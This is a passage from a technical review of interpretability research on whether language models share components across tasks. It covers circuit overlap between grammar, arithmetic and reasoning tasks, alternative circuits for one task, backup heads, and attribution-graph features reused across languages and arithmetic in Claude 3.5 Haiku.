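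Blocks can overlap between tasks even without superposition. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 86 of the 9,216 neurons in each block, so one block has room for the neurons of many tasks. Features separated the tasks no better than neurons did in this model, with a specificity gap of about 28% for features and 30% for neurons. This suggests that individual neurons don't often mix unrelated tasks. The feature dictionaries are imperfect and could hide a difference, but separate neurons within the same block explain much of the overlap.

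Real reuse is the explanation closest to a shared core. Reusing one mechanism could help a model generalise, for example by applying the same retrieval operation to names and truth values. Head 15.18 would fit this description. This explanation would need evidence that a shared component performs the same operation in different tasks, or that the rest of the model directs a flexible operation to different information. The case study of Llama 3.2 3B covers where the heads attend but does not establish what the 14 MLP blocks compute.

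Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, ran a more direct test on attention heads. Each prompt stated whether A connected to B, B to C, and A directly to C. They kept these facts the same and changed only the task, asking in one instruction whether there was a path from A through B to C and in another about the direct connection.

The output of one head was altered slightly to measure its effect on later heads and on the residual stream. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing the instruction from the path to the direct connection more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and almost eliminated its influence on the second. The pattern of influence among the same components also changed with the task in the other four models.

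Mohapatra and Bassett then edited an early activation in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B so that the model answered about a different fact from the one requested in the text. The same later heads responded to that other fact. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett also built two rules for predicting a later head's response from a change in an earlier head, one for the edited condition and one for the unedited condition. Using the rule that matched the condition reduced prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma compared with averaging the two rules, but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

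These heads do different work for different tasks, unlike a computer's power supply. Another experiment, with versions of the two models fine-tuned on graph tasks, gives some evidence of integration. The models had to check whether two connections both existed. The same change to an earlier head, representing one connection, affected a later head more when the other connection was present and the change could alter the answer. But Mohapatra and Bassett measured influence for only three selected heads in each model, on closely related tasks. Their results show that shared heads can work flexibly, but not that the MLP blocks in the core do.

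## Language, arithmetic and other domains compared

The human brain has largely separate networks for language and for reasoning. If language models have a similar organisation, two grammar tasks should share components with each other but not with arithmetic. Models show this separation, most clearly when researchers compare the highest-scoring neurons. It is weaker in the connections between components, and some of the overlap within a domain probably arises because the tasks require the same form of answer.

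### The hypothesis from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by comparing brain activity when people read sentences and when they read lists of invented words. The network responds to grammar and word meaning, in speech and writing, but not to music, mathematics or computer code. Kisako and colleagues cite a study of patients with severe aphasia who had lost much of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested expressions.

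In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this distinction to language models. They separated formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. Models were much better at formal competence. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that functional abilities might improve if models kept the two as separate as brains do. Some neuroscientists doubt that the separation in brains is so sharp. One experiment found priming between sentences and arithmetic expressions, meaning that the structure of one affected how people processed the other.

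If the hypothesis holds for models, circuits for formal tasks should overlap a lot with each other and very little with circuits for functional tasks.

### Grammar tasks against reasoning tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle tested this in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, using five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks included matching a verb to its subject, choosing "he" or "she", and forming the plural of an invented word. Their functional tasks included completing the sentence about Mary and John, Colored Objects, remembering which box holds an object, and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that restored 85% of the model's performance. The verb agreement circuit contained 0.7% of a model's edges on average, and the Colored Objects circuit 3%.

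| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.004 to 0.015, so even a formal and a functional task share far more edges than expected by chance. But formal tasks share hardly more edges with each other than with functional tasks, so the edges don't form anything like the brain's language network. The tasks that overlap strongly share a more specific operation. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, and the three tasks that involve tracking people or objects overlapped by 0.27 on average.

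Cross-task faithfulness separates the two groups better. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a cluster with no functional task in it. They got the same result when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with the individual numbers in the components' output vectors. But the formal tasks don't run on one common circuit, since one formal task's edge circuit typically restores only about a tenth of the performance on another (median 0.11).

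The researchers also checked whether functional circuits overlap with formal ones only because both kinds of task are worded in English. They added sums written in symbols (tested in one model) and a task in which the model repeats the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, so shared language processing explains little of the overlap.

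Most of the edges shared by every circuit involve MLP blocks. These shared edges span the full depth of the models, so they aren't just an early stage that prepares the input. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle call them an MLP backbone, which is the closest thing to a shared core in this study. Its size is unclear, however. Removing it from every circuit lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, which suggests it has few edges, but the paper also reports that the removal shrank the circuits by half or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because two equally large circuits with half their edges in common would overlap by 0.33.

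### The same sum in symbols and in words

A grammar task and a reasoning task differ in vocabulary and wording as well as in the ability they require. Kisako and colleagues controlled for this by using the same arithmetic expressions in several tasks. One task gave 2 * 1 + 3 and required the answer 5. Another gave the same expression in words and required "five". Two more required converting the expression from symbols to words or back, without calculating the answer. For comparison, they also included tasks on verb agreement, pronoun gender and naming the category a thing belongs to. They kept the top 2.5% of edges in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

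Edge overlap was generally low, but relatively high between the two calculation tasks and between the two conversion tasks. The table shows cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3 8B.

| Circuit | Sum in symbols | Sum in words | Converting symbols to words | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in symbols | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
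| Converting symbols to words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

In this model, the circuit found for sums written in words did as well on sums written in symbols as the circuit found for symbols. The two circuits were less interchangeable in Gemma 2 2B (0.26 compared with 0.41), but that model got only 41% of the sums in words right.

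The calculation circuits were useless for verb agreement and pronouns, but some language circuits partly worked on arithmetic. The verb agreement circuit restored 0.24 on sums written in symbols, 40% of what the calculation circuit restored. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for naming categories restored 0.34, compared with 0.58 for the calculation circuit. Language circuits may therefore contain general-purpose edges that calculation also needs, unless random circuits of the same size would perform as well.

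The language tasks didn't share one circuit here either. The verb agreement circuit restored about half the performance on pronouns, but the pronoun circuit restored only 0.22 on verb agreement. The circuit for naming categories scored below 0.10 on both.

Language and arithmetic could plausibly share a parsing operation, since sentences and sums both have nested structure. Kisako and colleagues asked models which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, and which word is the head of the smallest phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". In Qwen3 8B, the sentence-parsing circuit restored 0.18 on the arithmetic version, compared with 0.57 for that task's own circuit. The arithmetic-parsing circuit restored 0.14 on the sentences, compared with 0.69 for theirs. It also did poorly on calculating the sums (0.24). The researchers suggest that models may rely on memorised results and a collection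 of heuristics instead of first working out the order of operations, as a person would.

### Four domains in larger models

Functional competence covers abilities that rely on different brain networks. Han and colleagues therefore divided their 46 tasks into four domains, each matched to a brain network. Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic and computer code. Physical reasoning included judging whether an object would float, and social reasoning included inferring how someone feels.

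The top 0.1% of neurons for each task, scored at the last token of the prompt, numbered 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. The table shows, by domain, how much these sets overlapped and how much accuracy fell when one task's neurons received altered activations during another task. The figures are averages over six models, and accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | Neuron overlap within domain | Neuron overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
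|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

To test whether this pattern could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between average overlap within domains and across them. None of the shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one. A clustering algorithm given no labels also recovered nearly the same four groups. Its agreement with the domains was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

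The causal test matters because the scores came from plain attribution patching, which can be unreliable. It supports the separation for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, but the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. However, the size of the losses depends on the method. The inserted activations came from an input with a different answer, so they pushed the model towards a mistake. When Han and colleagues used average activations in Qwen2.5 32B instead, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. The domains still differed, but the model could often answer correctly without these neurons.

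Two further checks suggest that the test sentences alone don't produce the pattern. GPT-2 small can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, and its neurons separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Grouping the prompts by similarity of meaning recovered the domains less well, with agreement of at most 0.39.

The separation is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. With the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, compared with about 2.6% expected by chance. In Qwen2.5 32B, replacing that many neurons lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and 17 points in other domains. Disturbing any 5% of the neurons would probably cause some of the 17-point loss. But the wider sets could also include neurons that contribute moderately to every domain. A search for a core should look for these neurons, and the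 top 0.1% leaves most of them out. The scoring method, like patching in general, also misses neurons that do the same work for both versions of a prompt.

### How much overlap comes from the form of the answer

Tasks in the same domain often share a format as well as a kind of reasoning. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks that Han and colleagues used have the same template, with two solved examples, a new scenario and a short answer. Three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. Some of the overlap within these domains could come from the template, and the comparison of meanings might not detect this.

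In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five judging tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same or whether a review is positive. They kept the text to be judged the same and changed the form of the answer, asking for either a rating from 1 to 5 or a label such as "yes" or "no". A model's two answers can disagree. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

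In this model, the rating circuits for any two tasks shared about half of their components or more. Changing the answer format within one task changed the circuit considerably. Of 17 heads that the researchers analysed for the grammar task, nine belonged only to the rating circuit, five only to the yes/no circuit and three to both. The comparison is imperfect because the figure for different tasks includes MLP blocks, while the grammar figure covers only heads. Some of the overlap between tasks may come from producing the answer rather than making the judgment, because every rating circuit has to output a digit from 1 to 5.

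A steering experiment also points to the answer format, because the effect carried over between different tasks with the same format but not between two formats of the same task. Feldhus and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between well-rated and badly rated examples of one task, then added twice this difference to the same components during another task. In Qwen2.5 7B, a difference taken from grammar ratings raised the average rating for whether one statement is consistent with another from 2.75 to 4.94. A difference taken from the yes/no version of the sentence similarity task lowered ratings on that same task from 2.86 to 2.08. The other four models showed no large rise in this second test either.

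Feldhus and colleagues conclude that a shared "latent evaluator" makes the judgment and separate heads convert it into the required format. To test this, they took the shared components' activations from a prompt that deserved a high rating and inserted them into a yes/no prompt that deserved a "no". In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed between 66% and 100% of the answers to positive, depending on the task. More than half of the answers changed in only two of the 19 other combinations of model and task with results. The researchers attribute the weaker results mostly to the heads that produce the label, but they acknowledge that the shared components' activations could also depend on the format. The steering results leave a similar doubt, because the added difference could partly represent the digit 5 rather than a good judgment.

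The shared components are not clearly specific to judging. In Qwen2.5 7B, they consist of one head and nine MLP blocks. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%. Zeroing random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks lowered it further, to 20%, but those sets could come from any depth and so could include early blocks that nearly every task needs. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the shared components did more damage than removing random sets, lowering accuracy to 18% compared with 56%.

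Answer format matters much less in the arithmetic experiments, where circuits carried over from numerals to number words, possibly because each numeral corresponds to exactly one word, whereas turning a graded judgment into "yes" or "no" requires a cut-off. The scoring method can still make circuits appear shared. In Qwen3 8B, the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and categories restored 0.31 to 0.35 on the arithmetic parsing task when only the first token of the answer counted, such as the 2 in 2 * 5. These scores fell when Kisako and colleagues evaluated the whole answer.

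These results don't measure how much overlap comes from answer format in general, because Feldhus and colleagues compared different tasks only in the rating format. Comparing a grammar rating with a yes/no judgment of a review would show how much overlap remains when both the task and the format change.

### What modules would mean for a connective core

Evidence of specialised modules is compatible with a connective core, which needs such modules to connect, but it doesn't show that a core exists. Modules can also exchange information directly through the residual stream or pass it on in a fixed order. Han and colleagues found that only language neurons were present in substantial numbers in the early layers, while the middle and late layers contained neurons for all four domains. They suggest that a model first parses the text and then reasons about the result. This would require a path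 from language processing to each kind of reasoning, but not shared components through which all the domains communicate.

Replacing the most important neurons for formal reasoning lowered scores in the other domains by only 3 points on average, so these neurons don't seem to have a general role. They might have had one if models had an equivalent of the brain's multiple-demand network, which is used in formal reasoning and is active in many difficult tasks whatever their subject.

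Low overlap doesn't rule out a small shared core. It could consist of the few influential edges that Kisako and colleagues suspect several tasks share, or of the MLP backbone. To test whether either one integrates specialised information, researchers would need tasks that use several modules at once. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel, which can require deduction and an understanding of motives and of how a bullet travels, but the tasks they tested each isolate one ability.

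The school maths problems in Kisako and colleagues' study come closer to testing integration, because solving them takes both reading and arithmetic. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for sums written in symbols restored 0.80 of the performance on these problems, while the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and categories restored 0.23 to 0.33. But the original and altered problems differed only in their numbers, so the scores mostly didn't measure the reading that both versions required. The model also solved only 37% of the problems. Changing the story as well as the numbers would test integration better.

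## Different circuits for the same task

A task often has more than one circuit, but comparing the circuits of two tasks assumes that each has only one. A search can find a second circuit that does the task equally well with mostly different connections, and rewording the task or retraining the model can also change the circuit. This variation weakens claims about individual heads more than claims about sets of components or the roles they play.

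### A second circuit that works as well

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits, mainly in GPT-2 small. They represented the model as a graph with about 32,500 edges, in which each attention head's query, key, value and output are separate nodes. They then trained an on/off switch for every edge. The training favored circuits that have few edges, produce the right answer when all other edges contribute zero, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task when removed. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

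For the sentences about Mary and John, the first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289. Both always gave the right name, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would overlap by 1.9%. On eight other datasets, mostly about grammar, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by two searches with different random starting points overlapped by only 18.5% on the Mary and John sentences.

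The two circuits' nodes overlapped by 64.2%, so the circuits contain many of the same parts but connect them differently.

However, the search produces much of the node overlap. Both the penalty and the preference for small circuits are based on the number of edges, so an edge counts the same whether or not it adds a new node. The graph has about 590 nodes, and 1,158 edges have enough endpoints to touch each node almost four times. The two circuits therefore contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes. Random sets of these sizes would overlap by 54%, and the minimum possible overlap is 41%. A search that also penalised nodes might find circuits with far fewer nodes in common.

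### The edges that keep returning

Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times and concluded that the searches do not converge on a common core. The circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 edges were in all 20 circuits. But the shared fraction is bound to shrink as searches are added, because the total number of edges grows. If the roughly 930 edges in each circuit had been picked at random, there would be practically no chance of even one edge appearing in all 20. The 11 shared edges alone produced the right name over 90% of the time.

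Another result suggests that the shared edges matter. Without the first circuit's edges, the model still has 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but it chooses the right name only 46% of the time, while the second circuit alone always chooses correctly. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

Chen and colleagues then narrowed the 11 edges to three, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. This path alone gives the right answer 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is one of the negative movers in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so the path probably works by lowering the logit of the repeated name. Removing these edges from the full model had the following effects.

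| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

None of the three edges is necessary on its own, but when any two are missing, the model is wrong more often than right. However, when Chen and colleagues searched separately on two versions of the task, sentences that name Mary first and sentences that name John first, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges.

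### Why more than one circuit can work

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why alternative circuits exist. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output on each test example, so that a circuit's output is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. Those circuits will also make the same predictions if the right answer leads by a large enough margin. If there are enough circuits, at least one such pair will share few edges.

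The argument has two weaknesses. It shows that two circuits match each other, but assumes that they also match the full model. Its guarantee also fails when there are enough test examples, because the number of distinguishable output combinations grows exponentially with the number of examples. The proof allows one edge per component, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If each example had 100 distinguishable outputs, 23 examples would allow 10⁴⁶ combinations, more than the number of circuits. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

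The number of alternatives also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tested this with Edge Pruning, another search method that trains a switch for each edge. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when they only had to do the task, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that alternative circuits for copying rare and common words can also do the same work.

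### Variants of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the task's wording, difficulty or vocabulary instead of the search. They made 32 variants of four tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John, saying which object is in a given box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. In one variant of the first task, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

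The average overlap between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's examples overlapped by only 0.58, so many pairs of variants are about as similar as two circuits for the same variant. Replacing names with letters had a clearer effect, with overlaps of 0.30 to 0.39.

Another experiment gives a minimum Jaccard overlap between circuits for different tasks. Rai and colleagues mixed examples from two tasks and found one circuit for the mixture. Between 24% and 41% of its edges were in both tasks' own circuits. Since all the circuits are the same size, a shared fraction s implies an overlap of at least s/(2 − s), or 0.14 to 0.26 here. The true overlaps are probably not much higher, because an edge that scores highly on both tasks will usually score highly on the mixture.

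| Circuits compared | Edge overlap |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one variant's examples | 0.58 |
| Two variants of one task | 0.30–0.66 |
| Two different tasks | At least 0.14–0.26 |
| Two random sets | 0.026 |

Variants of one task therefore seem to share more edges than different tasks do, although the most distant variants share almost as few. Li and Subramani found an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks, but this can't be compared with these figures because they counted components rather than edges.

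Rai and colleagues also tested whether the circuit for one variant could perform another. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. With eight boxes in Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box restored 0.27 of the performance on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit. In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit did better on first-box questions than the first-box circuit did (1.22 compared with 0.80). The criterion for failure allows for random variation in the test examples but not for variation between circuits found from different examples of the same variant, so some of the failures may come from the circuit search.

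A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms and still be as faithful as separate circuits for each. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found for each task alone, and 98% of its edges were in at least one of those circuits. If what a researcher treats as one task similarly involves two mechanisms, a head that it shares with another task may belong to only one of them.

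Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. In all seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other, this grouping largely separated the two variants. For the remaining pairs, the circuits found in these groups were not consistently more distinct than those found in random groups.

### Stable roles and changing heads

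An operation that a mechanism requires, such as copying the name that a head attends to, can persist while the heads that perform it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by following Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training.

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a mover head after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which promoted the next item in a sequence, lost this role late in training, as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

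To test whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues re-identified the heads in each role at every checkpoint they examined. For each step of the indirect object circuit, they measured how much of the total effect came from heads with the expected role. Once the circuit had formed, this share was generally above 50%, and it was above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. Results were similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is good evidence for a stable algorithm on one simple task, but harder tasks may allow more alternative algorithms.

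Retraining the same architecture also changes the heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small transformer repeatedly from different random starting weights. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention patterns were most similar. In a model with eight layers, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in the deeper models, and stability fell as prompts became longer.

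These scores probably overstate the stability of early heads. Heads in the first layers resemble one another more than heads in the middle layers do, so a good match is easier to find. Two heads with similar attention patterns may also write different information. Bali and colleagues found that unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, though they measured its similarity differently. So training runs may arrive at similar internal representations through different heads.

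### Whether a head is a unit at all

Even within one trained model, an attention head may be the wrong unit for describing a role. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* argues that training constrains only the sum of what the heads add to the residual stream. Suppose a computation has to add 3 in some direction. Later layers receive the same total whether one head adds all 3, two heads add 1 and 2, or one head adds 5 while another subtracts 2.

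The paper tests this with small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the model has to track each one separately. Its estimates of the factors occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream, so they do not interfere. The attention heads are not always separated by factor, however. Some trained models have one head per factor, some combine several heads for one factor, and in others a single head contributes to several factors. The arrangement depends on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

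A head can therefore belong to two tasks' circuits while doing two unrelated jobs, with no exchange of information between them. To separate the jobs, the paper combines where each head attends with what it writes in each direction, then adds up the contributions of all the heads. The sum can reveal a precise computation even when no head makes sense on its own. Researchers studying real models don't know the correct computation in advance. The paper avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how often language models share heads in this way.

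*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices that determine where a language model's heads attend into smaller subcomponents, and finds that most subcomponents have non-zero weights in every head of their layer. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that computations span several heads, since a non-zero weight may have little effect.

### How backup heads can hide a hub

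A model can also change which heads perform a task within a single run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one layer of attention heads often appeared to make a later layer take over its function. As a result, a layer's direct effect on the output poorly predicted how much damage its removal caused.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much later components compensate when an attention head is removed. It compares the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with how far that logit falls after the removal. If the head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3.

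Self-repair can make a hub look less important than a specialised head. Suppose a hub adds 2 to the logit difference on each of ten tasks, and backup components make up 70% of the loss when an experimenter removes it. The measured loss is then 0.6 per task. A specialised head that adds 1 on one of those tasks and has no backup shows a loss of 1, so it ranks above the hub on that task. If shared functions are more likely to have backups, ablation will systematically underestimate their importance.

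Measuring direct effects avoids the compensation, but it misses a head's effects through later components, which should account for most of a connective core's influence. A better test would remove the candidate hub together with its backups and compare the damage with that from removing a similar set of other heads. The comparison is needed because removal can also exaggerate a component's importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* notes that later components sometimes work worse after an ablation, which adds to the damage from losing the head's own contribution.

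Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits, unlike backups, are all active during normal operation. Their accuracy tests can't establish this, because each test runs a circuit while about 96% of the model's edges contribute nothing. A circuit that works under these conditions may contribute little when the whole model is running.

### Which claims about hubs survive

Claims about single heads are the most vulnerable when they depend on membership in a circuit. Head 15.18 of Llama 3.2 3B is in all six of Li and Subramani's circuits, but each circuit comes from one search with one attribution method. Researchers would need to find the head again with other examples and methods before calling it a hub. Evidence from removing a head from the full model is less vulnerable because it doesn't assume that a task has only one circuit. Without head 1.29, Llama 3.1 8B lost 81 points on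 maths problems. But that result applies to one trained model, and another training run could give the same role to a different head or spread it over several.

Claims about a set of parts are stronger when repeated searches keep finding the set and removing it does more damage than removing a matched control. The three edges in GPT-2 small partly meet this standard, since they appear in all 20 circuits and removing any two of them makes the model fail, but they apply to only one task. The evidence of sharing is stronger for the 80 heads that Zheng and Shi found for distracting answers, because removing them had the predicted effect across many relations. The core of 17 components in Llama 3.2 3B has not yet been shown to recur in repeated searches.

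Claims about roles have the best support, because several roles persist across checkpoints and model sizes even when the heads change. But these claims are also the weakest evidence for a connective core. In GPT-2 XL, two tasks both used mover heads, but their lists of the ten most important heads did not overlap. If different heads perform the same operation for different tasks, the tasks share a method but may not share a set of components that combines their information.

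## Features reused from one attribution graph to the next

The circuits compared so far identify the parts that matter for a whole task, but seldom show what a shared part contributes. An attribution graph traces how a model arrives at one word on one prompt, using features whose meaning researchers can often recognise. If the same feature appears in the graphs for two prompts, researchers can check whether it does the same job in both. Anthropic's researchers found features reused across languages, and between arithmetic problems and ordinary text. But each of these features keeps a single meaning wherever it appears, so its reuse differs from that of a component that serves unrelated tasks.

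### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if what it finds there exceeds a threshold. It can then contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. The imitation of the third block's output, for example, is

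ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the features in the first three layers, and the W matrices contain what those features write to the third block's output. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

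The graph for a single prompt then takes four steps.

1. The researchers replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features. They add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output exactly matches the real model's.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values these had on the prompt. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear.
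3. They calculate an edge from each active feature to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activation by a weight. The weight measures how well what it writes, carried along by the residual stream and the frozen heads, matches what the later feature reads. If a feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, the edge is 2.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer through all paths. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten.

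In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped related features by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

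An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, so its findings need testing in the real model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The later steps therefore work for more than one state, and they combine the state with the request for a capital to produce the answer.

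### The same features in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The groups they labelled as multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The other 10 had too little influence on at least one of the answers to stay in its graph. Neither count measures how much the complete graphs overlap, because both leave out the features the researchers labelled as specific to one language.

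Interventions give better evidence that the languages share a mechanism. The researchers changed three parts of the computation separately:

- They replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
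- They replaced the features that detect the prompt's language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first change took effect only when the synonym features were about four times as active as on the prompt they came from. This result shows that the later steps can use the same signal in all three languages, but not that they respond to it as readily at normal strength.

To see whether sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. At each layer, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between two languages and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language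 model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase over the smaller model was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French, which are written in a different script from Chinese.

The comparison has the same weakness as the count of 20, since an active feature may have no influence on the output. Each model also needs its own dictionary of features, so some of the difference between models could come from the dictionaries. Multilingual features can also favor English, since those that promote "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations.

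### Addition features outside arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. The second path depends on a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, much like an entry in a memorised addition table.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature activates when the summed contributions from the two numbers exceed a threshold. Suppose a feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two pairs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each number contributes the same amount in either arrangement. If the first two inputs exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, so the feature would also respond to a pair that doesn't add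 up to 5. Features for particular combinations of digits avoid this problem, and later features can combine those that give the same result.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without any explicit sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements. An observation starts at minute 6, and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contains five recognisable features from the arithmetic graphs, along with features for the journal's founding date.

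When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 6 + 9 ends in 5 and 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature therefore does the same calculation in a citation as in a sum. Li and Subramani found that addition depended on its own components more than most tasks did. The citation example suggests that components that look specific to addition may also be used in other kinds of text, which a comparison of named tasks would not show.

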